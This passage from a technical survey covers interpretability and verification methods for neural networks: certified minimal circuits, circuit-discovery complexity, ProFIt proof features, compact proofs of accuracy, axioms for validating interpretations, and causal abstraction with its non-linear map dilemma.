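The full network is only quasi-minimal because v6 is unnecessary. (Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their example, but that circuit is also locally minimal.) We can't remove any single component from the circuit with v1, v2 and v3, but we can remove v2 and v3 together.

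The last two circuits in the table are both faithful on every input, and neither has a superfluous part. But they compute the same function with different algorithms: v1 copies x2, while v2 and v4 compute x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2). So a proof that a circuit is faithful and subset-minimal shows that its parts are enough to produce the output, but not what those parts do or how the network computes its output.

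Hadad and colleagues tentatively attempted this for a photograph of a bird by comparing a sampled circuit with a certified one that had an additional filter in the first layer. A small adversarial change had altered mainly the area below the bird. The three filters the circuits shared responded weakly or negatively there, while the additional filter responded strongly. Hadad and colleagues suggest that this filter may stabilise the signal in the altered area. This is plausible, but it is based on a few images of filter activity. The certificate covers the circuit's output and doesn't support any particular account of what the filter is for.

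### How hard it is to find a small circuit

Even the MNIST network's 34 neurons allow about 17 billion circuits, so a tool can't try every circuit in a large network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether an algorithm could avoid such a search. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when everything else is removed.

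For one given input, deciding whether a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons exists is NP-complete. A single run is enough to check a proposed circuit. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, the problem is Σp2-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. Checking a proposed circuit then requires proving that it agrees with the network on every input, which is itself a hard verification problem.

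Adolfi and colleagues use this difference to help explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches a network on a test set but not on other inputs. They also prove that the problem remains hard for shallow networks, and that under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. Even for networks with one hidden layer, it is also hard to explain an output by finding a small set of input features that determines it whatever values the other features take.

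A quasi-minimal circuit for a single input, however, is easy to find. A tool can list the neurons in any order and remove the first k of them. Removing none leaves the output intact, and we can assume that removing all of them breaks it, so there must be some k at which the output is still intact but removing one more neuron breaks it. The tool can find such a k by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. But only that one neuron is certain to matter, and many of the others in the circuit may be superfluous.

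Adolfi and colleagues suspect that popular automated methods, which remove components one at a time when removal has little effect, succeed mainly at finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would help explain why the methods' results vary so much between tasks and often include unnecessary parts.

Adolfi and colleagues add that these results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can have easier versions. Trained networks might also have structure that makes the search easier, although they think the evidence so far is against this. For a single input, researchers could translate the search into a standard logic problem and use existing solvers, which often do well in practice.

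Hadad and colleagues take a similar approach to finding the smallest certified circuit. They look for small groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks the guarantee, then use a solver to find the smallest set that includes at least one member of each group. If every faithful circuit must also include at least one member of each group, the size of this set is a lower bound on the size of a faithful circuit. On MNIST, some circuits from the ordinary search matched the bound, which would prove that no smaller ones exist.

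The bound is valid only if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This condition fails in the XOR network, where v1 alone is faithful but removing v2 from the full network changes the output. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds for circuits that are both input-robust and patching-robust, provided that the region used for patching contains the input region and that any values components take for different inputs can also occur together. The last requirement is strict. For example, a network with two neurons that copy the same input violates it, because those neurons can never have different values.

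## What proofs show about a network's features

Certifying a circuit does not show what its parts do. Researchers have tried to learn more from proofs in two ways. One is to take a proof that a verifier found automatically and look for the neurons and pixels it depends on. The other is to start with a person's explanation of a network and measure how much it shortens a proof.

### Taking a robustness proof apart

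The facts an analyser proves about ordinary software, such as 0 ≤ R < B for the division program, often make sense to a programmer. A robustness proof for a network consists of bounds on thousands of neurons, which may mean nothing to a person. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2024) presents ProFIt, a tool for finding out whether such proofs make sense to people.

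ProFIt analyzes the last hidden layer because the network's scores are weighted sums of that layer's neuron values. The verifier bounds these neurons jointly with a single shape, such as a zonotope. ProFIt projects the shape onto each neuron to get an interval [l, u] containing every value the neuron can take for the permitted inputs. Banerjee and colleagues call this interval a *proof feature*.

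To prove robustness, the verifier has to show that the correct label's lead over any other label never falls below zero. If a neuron has weight c in this lead, removing the neuron changes the lead by at most

|c| × max(|l|, |u|),

which ProFIt uses as the feature's priority. Suppose a layer has four neurons:

| Neuron | Weight in the lead | Range | Priority | Smallest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
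| n1 | 3 | [2, 3] | 9 | 6 |
| n2 | −1 | [0, 2] | 2 | −2 |
| n3 | 1 | [1, 1.5] | 1.5 | 1 |
| n4 | −0.5 | [0, 1] | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The lead is at least 6 − 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 4.5, so the network is robust. ProFIt then tests whether the half with the highest priorities, n1 and n2, is enough for the proof by setting the outgoing weights of n3 and n4 to zero. The lead is still at least 4, so ProFIt drops n3 and n4. It then tests n1 alone, gets 6, and drops n2. If a half is not enough for the proof, ProFIt keeps that half permanently and continues with the rest. A layer of 1,000 neurons needs about ten such checks.

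Banerjee and colleagues applied this to networks trained in four ways: ordinary training, certified training, adversarial training (which uses images altered by an attack) and COLT, which combines certified and adversarial training. For each network, they took 500 test images and simplified every proof that α-CROWN (CROWN with adjustable slopes) found. Each pixel could change by up to 0.02 for MNIST and 0.2/255 for CIFAR-10.

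| Network | Proofs | Neurons in the layer | Mean features kept, random order | Mean features kept, ProFIt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 459 | 100 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 415 | 1,000 | 93.3 | 6.0 |
| MNIST, COLT | 480 | 100 | 14.5 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, certified | 482 | 100 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 277 | 100 | 30.4 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 298 | 100 | 31.2 | 9.7 |
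| CIFAR-10, COLT | 267 | 250 | 30.1 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, certified | 265 | 256 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

These sets are small enough to inspect, but a proof that uses only their features may not hold for the original network. In the example, dropping n2 raised the bound from 4 to 6 because n2 counted against the correct label. The remaining proof applies to a network without n2, n3 and n4. Knowing that n1 lies in [2, 3] doesn't prove that the original network is robust, since n2 could be large enough to cancel n1. The sufficient explanations in the previous section are stricter because they hold even when the pixels outside the set vary.

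### From "meaningless" to "untrustworthy"

ProFIt turns a proof feature into a picture by calculating how the midpoint of the interval moves as the permitted change to each pixel grows. This can miss a pixel that matters, because the midpoint doesn't move if a larger change to the pixel widens the interval equally at both ends. An earlier version of the paper, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), instead averaged ordinary gradients over 100 random images from the region, and its pictures led to the same conclusions.

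In networks with ordinary training, the top feature responds to parts of the object but also to background pixels. In certifiably trained networks, the top feature ignores most of the background but also misses some of the object. Adversarially trained networks fall in between, and Banerjee and colleagues think COLT's pictures match the objects best. They argue that a trustworthy network should both be robust and have proofs that reflect "human-aligned internal representations", and they suggest using ProFIt to choose between equally robust networks.

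Switching to another verifier left the top feature unchanged in more than 95% of cases. This shows that the pictures are not specific to α-CROWN. The support is limited, though, because the priority multiplies a weight that is the same for every verifier by that verifier's bound on the same neuron.

It is harder to justify treating a strange picture as a reason for distrust. Banerjee and colleagues call any background pixel "spurious", whether a good classifier needs it or could be misled by it. Filling in the left side of a 3 turns it into an 8, so a good classifier has to check that those pixels are empty. But relying on the water in a photograph of a ship could cause mistakes when the ship is in a dry dock.

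Within the region the proof covers, a network's reliance on the background does no harm, because no permitted change to the background can alter the network's answer. That reliance could still cause errors on other images, and the natural way to check is to change the backgrounds and count the errors. The pictures show only a few representative images, so they can suggest this test but can't replace it.

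Banerjee and colleagues also point out that two networks with identical outputs can have different proof features. Such networks make the same mistakes, so neither is safer to use, even if the picture of one network's proof features looks more sensible. Certified training produces clean pictures but often reduces accuracy, so a clean picture doesn't by itself mean that a network is better.

### Putting the explanation in first

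Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, first find out how a network operates and then use this knowledge to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all inputs. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the network's weights with a written argument that, whatever the weights are, this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

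We can prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without understanding the network. Running it on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most operations, while doing nothing proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, the bound rises in proportion to the number of inputs we test, as Jason Gross explains in an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. For example, if the network is always right, running it on half the inputs proves that its accuracy is at least 50%. An explanation of the network is useful if it gives a better bound than this for the same number of operations.

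The proof assumes that the parts of the network the explanation leaves out take whatever values would reduce accuracy most. A wrong explanation can therefore make the guarantee loose but not false.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers, each trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks have a single attention layer and no ReLUs. On average, they get 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 17 million) possible sequences right.

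The network gives each number an attention score that rises with its size and hardly depends on anything else, then copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. If the largest number is 50 and the others are all 45, the 50 gets about 99% of the attention, but if the others are all 49, it gets only about 53%.

One group of proofs uses the fact that an attention layer outputs a weighted average. For example, a network might answer 50 for every sequence that contains 50, ends in 20 and has no other numbers except 7. If it does the same with 31 in place of 7, it must also answer 50 for a sequence that contains 50, 7 and 31 and ends in 20. So the program only has to check combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For each combination, it assumes the worst possible order.

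To consider only pairs of numbers, the program has to use the network's mechanism. Numbers well below the maximum get little attention, so the program can treat them as one group and assume the worst case for what the network copies from them. It also bounds the last number's direct effect on the scores separately from the largest number's effect.

Such separate bounds can be very loose. Suppose f is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, while g is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. Their sum is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. If g depends mostly on y and only slightly on a third variable, the program can avoid this by adding g's average for each y to f before taking the minimum. Without this adjustment, the proof by pairs guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9%, half of what it guarantees with the adjustment.

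| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Free parameters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Pairs, with attention scores simplified | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column shows what Gross and colleagues call *unexplained dimensionality*, which is how many numbers we would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation is right. Without an explanation, we need 64 output scores for each of the 17 million sequences. The simplification in the last row replaces the full table of attention scores with one score for each number, and bounds the remainder. With a cruder bound on the remainder, the proved accuracy falls to 28.4%. The simplified proof would save operations on larger networks, but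 not on one this small.

Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs require more understanding, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. For the second claim, they compared different networks using the same proof strategy. The more closely a network's attention scores followed the simplified version, the tighter the bound. In the clearest case, the closeness of this match accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness between networks.

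Support for the first claim is more mixed. By far the largest saving, from 140 trillion operations to 34 million, comes from the proof with three numbers, which depends mainly on the network's architecture and uses little of the mechanism. Adding the rest of the explanation reduces the work by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee from 95% to 70%. Here, understanding lets a very short proof guarantee something when it would otherwise guarantee almost nothing, but it does not make the proof both shorter and tighter.

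### Errors that cancel in the network but not in the proof

The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. The table is very close to its simplified version, and each of the four matrices is also close to a simple one, with a small remainder. Simplifying the matrices separately and never multiplying them out would take even fewer operations. But the error bound would then have to allow for the four remainders combining in the worst possible way. This makes the bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy guarantee becomes worthless.

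Gross and colleagues call this problem *compounding structureless errors*. Suppose a score contains 10,000 small errors, each either 0.001 or −0.001. If the signs are unrelated, the total error is usually about 0.1 in size. A proof that doesn't track the signs has to allow for a total error of 10. In a deep network, the bound for the next layer builds on this loose bound and becomes even looser.

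Interval analysis also misses a cancellation in network B from earlier, but that cancellation has a short explanation: the two ReLUs always have the same value. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the noise cancels.

In the interview with Filan, Gross says one possible remedy is to train the network further so that the noise disappears. This doesn't work for noise from other circuits, which need those values for their own tasks. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so circuits that use different directions barely disturb one another. But proving this for 10,000 directions would require checking about 50 million pairs. Gross suggests rearranging the network so that the directions follow a system that is easier to check. Gross and colleagues also mention replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates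 of typical behaviour (discussed in a later section).

### Testing rival explanations

Compact proofs can help decide between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues had earlier believed that such networks work by multiplying matrices that represent the rearrangements, whereas Dashiell Stander and colleagues believed that each neuron sorts rearrangements into classes, such as those that send object 2 to position 4.

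Wu and colleagues found a structure that both accounts had missed. In an idealised version of the network, the score of a candidate answer z for the inputs x and y depends only on

x⁻¹ z y⁻¹,

where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. This expression leaves every object in place exactly when z is the right answer. The right answer therefore has the same lead for every pair of inputs, and a single run is enough to check all 14,400. The program then bounds how far the trained network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.

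On 100 trained networks, this took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The proved accuracy was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the failing networks departed from the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the neurons it requires. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average proved accuracy was 91.7%. The classes proposed by Stander's team gave a proved accuracy of 0% for every network.

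Stander's team tested their explanation by changing values inside the network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for which the explanation cannot be true and found effects in the same direction, so the proofs were the more demanding test. But Wu and colleagues warn against reading too much into a failed proof, since there is no mechanical way to translate an informal explanation into a proof. The neurons do sort rearrangements into classes, as Stander's team observed, and the proof may have failed because that observation is incomplete or because the program made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

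### Opening up an MLP layer

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that contain its ReLUs or similar functions. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer that has an MLP layer of 512 neurons. The transformer adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but they had only checked the connection between the two by running every input.

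Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. For a few frequencies k, which are multiples of 2π/59, it computes roughly

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one value of φ, like one of the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve.

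This explanation lets us bound the layer's error without running the layer on any input. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so a narrow rectangle can't be far from it. The number of operations grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. For the four main frequencies, the program proved upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error, while the actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. Much of the gap is again due to cancellation. Where one rectangle is too high and its neighbour too low, their errors partly offset each other, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this without much more computation. Even so, trying to shorten the proof led them to a mechanism that others had overlooked in a network many researchers thought they understood.

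### Writing the proofs automatically

People had to devise each of these proofs for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct a proof from a crosscoder instead. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns a list of features and represents a model's internal values at many layers as sums of a few of them. If the features never affected one another, a program could run each feature through the model once instead of running the model on every input.

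Features affect one another at a ReLU. If one feature adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2, the neuron outputs 1. Separately, they would give 3 and 0, for a total of 3. The proof has to bound this difference. With current crosscoders, the total bound is too large to guarantee anything about a whole model, but it is still informative within a single MLP layer.

The error term also measures how strongly features interact. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at each neuron accounted for an average of 30% of the feature contributions. Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's values. In one test, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, up from 10% without the penalty.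 This resembles certified training, which adapts a network to its analyser, except that the penalty changes only the crosscoder's description of the language model, not the model itself.

Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to test whether similar features remain active when someone rewords a sentence. In one layer of GPT-2, they could prove this for only two or three of the 20 strongest features, even after training the feature list to make verification easier. GPT-2 itself may be the reason, since it changed its predicted next word for 21% of the sentences when one word was replaced by a synonym.

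### What the length of a proof measures

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks, but the proofs were so hard to obtain that it gradually became a way to grade explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, rate compact proofs above three other approaches to interpretability because the tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. (Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements.) They add that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

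Comparing proof lengths can settle some questions that completeness leaves open. For the counter that adds 2, the proof by parity needs only one general fact, whereas the proof with 51 groups has to check each group.

ProFIt offers no comparable score. It works on any network that a verifier can handle and needs no prior explanation, but the viewer has to interpret the pictures, and nothing in the method reveals a mistaken interpretation. A compact proof requires someone to come up with an explanation first, but a mistake in it makes the result less precise. The two methods also start from different properties, robustness for ProFIt and accuracy for compact proofs. If a classifier always gives the same answer, a proof of its robustness can be valid without using any neurons. A compact proof would be just as easy, but it would also show how rarely the answer is right.

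A short proof can still be hard to read. Gross counts only the time needed to check a proof, not to find it. A proof based on a crosscoder would list the active features and their strengths for every word in the dataset. A computer might check this proof much faster than it could run the model, but a person would still have to work out what the features mean.

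## An interpretation as an abstraction function

Researchers who use compact proofs judge an explanation by the guarantee it supports. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2025) instead compares an explanation with the network step by step, much as a program analyst compares an abstract semantics with the concrete one. Somesh Jha co-wrote both this paper and the original CEGAR paper.

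This approach treats a network as a program made of layers, and an interpretation as a second program in a language people can read. Both programs must have the same number of steps. The network's steps work on activations (the values its neurons take), while the readable program's steps work on symbols, such as the clauses of a logical formula. The researcher therefore has to supply a translation in each direction. After step i, the abstraction function αᵢ converts activations to symbols, and the concretization function γᵢ converts symbols back to activations.

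Interpretability researchers already use functions like α, called *probes*. A probe is a small model trained to predict a feature, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. The network may not use that feature, even if the probe predicts it well. One way to check is to write the feature back into the activations with γ and run the rest of the network.

### The four axioms

Let t be the network and h₁, …, hₙ the steps of the readable program. On input x, let Tᵢ(x) be the network's activations after i steps and Hᵢ(x) the readable program's symbols after i steps. Let Rᵢ be the part of the network after step i.

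| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x) | After i steps, the symbols read from the network match the readable program's |
| 2. Component equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) | Step i matches when it starts from symbols read from the network |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x))) | The network's answer stays the same if the readable program does the first i steps |
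| 4. Component replaceability | t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) | The answer stays the same if the readable program does only step i |

For every step i, each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a chosen distribution. Apart from this allowance for errors, axiom 2 has the same form as the equation for a complete abstraction, α∘F = F#∘α, with hᵢ as the abstract transformer F#.

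Axioms 1 and 3 are there because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps satisfies axiom 2 with ε = 0.05, the errors could all fall on different inputs, and the readable program could have gone wrong on every input by the last step.

Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε by counting failures on test inputs, and they report an upper bound with 95% confidence. All the error figures below for their two case studies are such bounds.

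### A network that solves 2-SAT

The main case study is a small transformer that solves 2-SAT, the version of 3-SAT with two literals (variables or their negations) in each clause. The network receives ten clauses with up to five variables and has to answer "satisfiable" if some assignment makes them all true, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise. It has two blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, and gets 99.76% of test formulas right.

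In the first block, the position of each clause's second literal takes information mainly from that clause's two literals. The second block then attends mostly to these positions. Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the first block parses the text into a list of clauses.

The second block's MLP layer has 512 neurons, but only 34 have a noticeable effect on the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. For example, neuron 10 is most active on formulas that TFFFF satisfies, where the five letters give the truth values of x0 to x4. The network therefore seems to try assignments by brute force. Faster methods for 2-SAT exist, but five variables have only 32 possible assignments.

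The readable program splits the text into clauses, evaluates one condition for each of the 34 neurons, and returns "satisfiable" if any condition is true.

To define α₁, Palumbo and colleagues computed a typical vector for each possible clause. α₁ compares the activations at a clause's position with these vectors and picks the clause whose vector is most similar. If the order of the two literals in a clause is ignored, α₁ recovered the right clauses for all 80,000 test formulas, which gives an ε of 0.0000374. If the order must also match, ε rises to 0.849, but the order doesn't change the formula's meaning and has little effect on the second block.

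γ₁ writes the typical vector for each clause and fills the other positions with averages. This substitution changes the network's answer more often than the perfect match might suggest, with an ε of 0.042. The vectors that γ₁ replaces contain information beyond the clause itself, and some of it affects the answer.

### Two readings of the same neurons

For the second step, Palumbo and colleagues tried two ways of describing the neurons. The simpler one lists assignments and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. Some assignments make a neuron less active, so the other uses small decision trees, which can also include exceptions. For neuron 36, the simple rule is "TTFFF satisfies the formula", and the decision tree adds "and FTFTF does not".

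| | Simple rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| ε for the state of the 34 neurons (axioms 1 and 2) | 0.309 | 0.182 |
| ε for the answer after writing that state back (axioms 3 and 4) | 0.0029 | 0.0128 |

The simple rules predict the network's answer better but what happens inside it worse, so a researcher who checked only the answers would choose the less accurate account of the neurons.

The published rules suggest why the order reverses. According to the decision trees, two of the 32 assignments, TFTFF and TTTFT, activate no neuron. If one of these is a formula's only solution, the program with decision trees wrongly outputs "unsatisfiable". The simple rules include both assignments, for neurons 10 and 55.

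A wrong prediction for one neuron counts as an error in the first row of the table but often has no effect on the answer. Several neurons may recognise the same formula, and the program needs only one of them to be active. Even the decision trees can be wrong about at least one neuron for up to 18% of formulas.

The results also depend on how γ₂ turns the symbols back into neuron values. α₂ counts a neuron as active if its value exceeds 0.5, but γ₂ gives active neurons a value of 2. Without this amplification, ε for the answer rises from 0.0029 to 0.135 with the simple rules and from 0.0128 to 0.249 with the decision trees. In the real network, the values of several moderately active neurons may have to add up to produce the answer "satisfiable". The readable program replaces this sum with a logical "or", and γ₂ compensates by giving active neurons a larger value than they often have in the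 network.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested what the prefix axioms add by replacing 1% of the clauses from the program's first step with random ones. Under axiom 2, ε stayed the same for the second and third steps, because that axiom starts each step from the network's own state. Under axiom 1, ε rose from 0.182 to 0.212 for the second step and from 0.0128 to 0.0315 for the third.

### When the verdict depends on rounding

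The second case study re-examines a transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. Yip and colleagues studied the same task with modulus 59. According to Nanda's team, the network first represents the two numbers, a and b, as sines and cosines at five frequencies. It then computes cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for each frequency w and uses these values to score every candidate answer. The team had evidence similar to what axioms 2 and 4 require, but none for axioms 1 and 3.

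The axioms require exact equality, which suits a list of clauses but not continuous values, so Palumbo and colleagues had to decide which values count as equal. For the first step, they rounded to three decimal places. For the second, they treated two states as equal if both had the same effect on the later steps of the network and of the readable program. With these choices, the explanation matched the network on every test input, and ε was 0.000335. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, ε for axioms 1 and 2 was 1, the worst possible result.

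Neither result shows whether the account of the second step is right. The first definition of equality ignores any difference that doesn't affect later steps, so it adds little to a test of the final answer. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this definition limits how well axioms 1 and 2 can check the network's internal behaviour. The second definition may be too strict, because the step produces ten numbers and a small deviation in one can change how it rounds. Measuring how far apart the values are would be more informative than testing whether they are equal.

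### What the axioms give up

Palumbo and colleagues take α and γ from abstract interpretation but not its guarantee of soundness, which covers every input. Their axioms allow errors and depend on a distribution, which for 2-SAT is random formulas with ten clauses. An ε of 0.0000374 allows the program to misread about one formula in 27,000. This bound doesn't apply to formulas from another source, where the rare cases might be much more common.

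γ also changes, from returning every value that a description covers, as in a Galois connection, to returning a single representative. α₁ maps many slightly different vectors to the same clause, but γ₁ always returns the same vector for that clause, so axiom 3 tests the network's answer only for that vector. To get a guarantee in the original sense, we would have to show that the network gives the same answer for every vector that α₁ maps to the clause. This would mean running the rest of the network on sets of activations, as verifiers do, which loses precision.

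The axioms are easier to check, but they require a complete explanation. Palumbo and colleagues considered applying them to a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". They did not carry out a full evaluation because the published account does not fully explain important parts of the circuit. For example, some attention heads stop the network from repeating "John", but the account doesn't specify whether they transmit the name itself or its position. Without knowing this, we can't write down the symbols that α should read.

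### Swapping activations between inputs

In *causal abstraction*, an older way of testing an interpretation, researchers intervene on both the network and the proposed algorithm and check whether the effects match. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that receives two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and compares the two results.

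Suppose we run the network on the pairs (pentagon, pentagon) and (triangle, square). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". We then run the network on an input whose second pair is (triangle, triangle), record the activations of the neurons that supposedly store whether the second pair matches, and insert them into the first run. If the account is right, the answer changes to "true". This is an *interchange intervention*, and *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

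Individual neurons often contribute to several concepts, so researchers usually look for combinations of neurons. *Distributed alignment search* learns a rotation of the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. The rotation is an *alignment map*, a reversible function that is supposed to separate the algorithm's variables.

Geiger and colleagues describe abstract interpretation as a special case of causal abstraction, where α maps network states to algorithm states and γ is its inverse. Palumbo and colleagues reply that this inverse gives a set whenever several activations have the same meaning, which may make it impractical to use. They also object that interchange intervention accuracy compares only final answers, so it doesn't directly test whether the intermediate states match. However, an interchange intervention uses activations from a real run, so it avoids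 γ₂'s problem of writing values that the network seldom produces. Combining activations from two runs can still create a state unlike any that occurs normally.

*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also reuses real activations. It replaces a component's activations with those from a randomly chosen input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and checks whether the network performs as before. It is closer to the original concretization function than Palumbo and colleagues' γ is, in that it samples many of the values a description covers.

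However, causal scrubbing can't distinguish some explanations that assign different computations to the same component. Suppose a component computes 1/x for a positive input x, but a hypothesis says it stores x and a later component takes the reciprocal. Any two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so the replacement never changes anything, and both explanations pass. Interchange interventions have the same weakness.

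Palumbo and colleagues' axioms can distinguish the two accounts if α and γ have to be linear. A linear α can recover x from 1/x for at most two positive values of x, because a straight line meets the curve 1/x at no more than two points with positive x. If α can be any function, it can take the reciprocal itself, and the wrong account satisfies the axioms because they don't test for computation in α.

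### Any network can match almost any algorithm

An unrestricted α can do far more than take a reciprocal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, causal abstraction can match any network to any algorithm under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
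- Every possible output has at least one set of activations in each layer that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map recover the network's input, and the third lets it set activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The map performs the algorithm's computation, and the network provides little more than a record of the input and a way to produce an output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

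The same argument applies to the four axioms. Take any readable program that gives the same final answers as the network, however different its steps are. Let αᵢ identify the input from the activations and then run the first i steps of the readable program on it. Axioms 1 and 2 then hold by construction. Let γᵢ run the remaining steps on the given symbols to get the program's answer, and return any activations that make the network give that answer. Axioms 3 and 4 then hold too, and all four hold with ε = 0. Palumbo and colleagues concede a similar point for the 1/x example, and expect analysts to prefer explanations that keep the computation in the readable program, but the axioms do not require this.

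Sutter and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training can find such maps. Using a small network for a version of the task with two pairs, they compared rotation-like linear maps with non-linear maps made from a reversible neural network. With linear maps, accuracy for the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer stores the two intermediate results there. However, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The most complex map still reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

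They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, and less accurately with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

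These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. But training did not always find an accurate map. For one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first shape, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, because the network seems to retain the necessary information.

### Restricting the map to straight lines

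The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. During the training of the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of the linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, while an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect from the start. The linear map gives a more informative test because an untrained model fails it.

Linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways, and evidence is growing that some networks do this. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues do not assume linearity in their theory and want to treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of map a dilemma because linear maps may be too weak, while unrestricted maps can find almost anything.

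A linear map can also make a variable appear to affect a model's output when it doesn't. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose we add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The neuron can't affect the output, but a linear map can still make gender appear to control the verb.

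For example, suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and another coordinate is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Both subjects are singular, so their coordinates are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). Along the direction that weights both coordinates equally, their sums are −3 and 1. Copying the woman's value along this direction into the man's sentence raises the sum by 4, which adds 2 to each coordinate. The result is (0, 1), and the model now writes "are". The direction combines a coordinate that distinguishes the inputs with one that affects the output, although the model never connects them.

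The 2026 paper calls this a *parasite feature*. It proves that a suitable invertible linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

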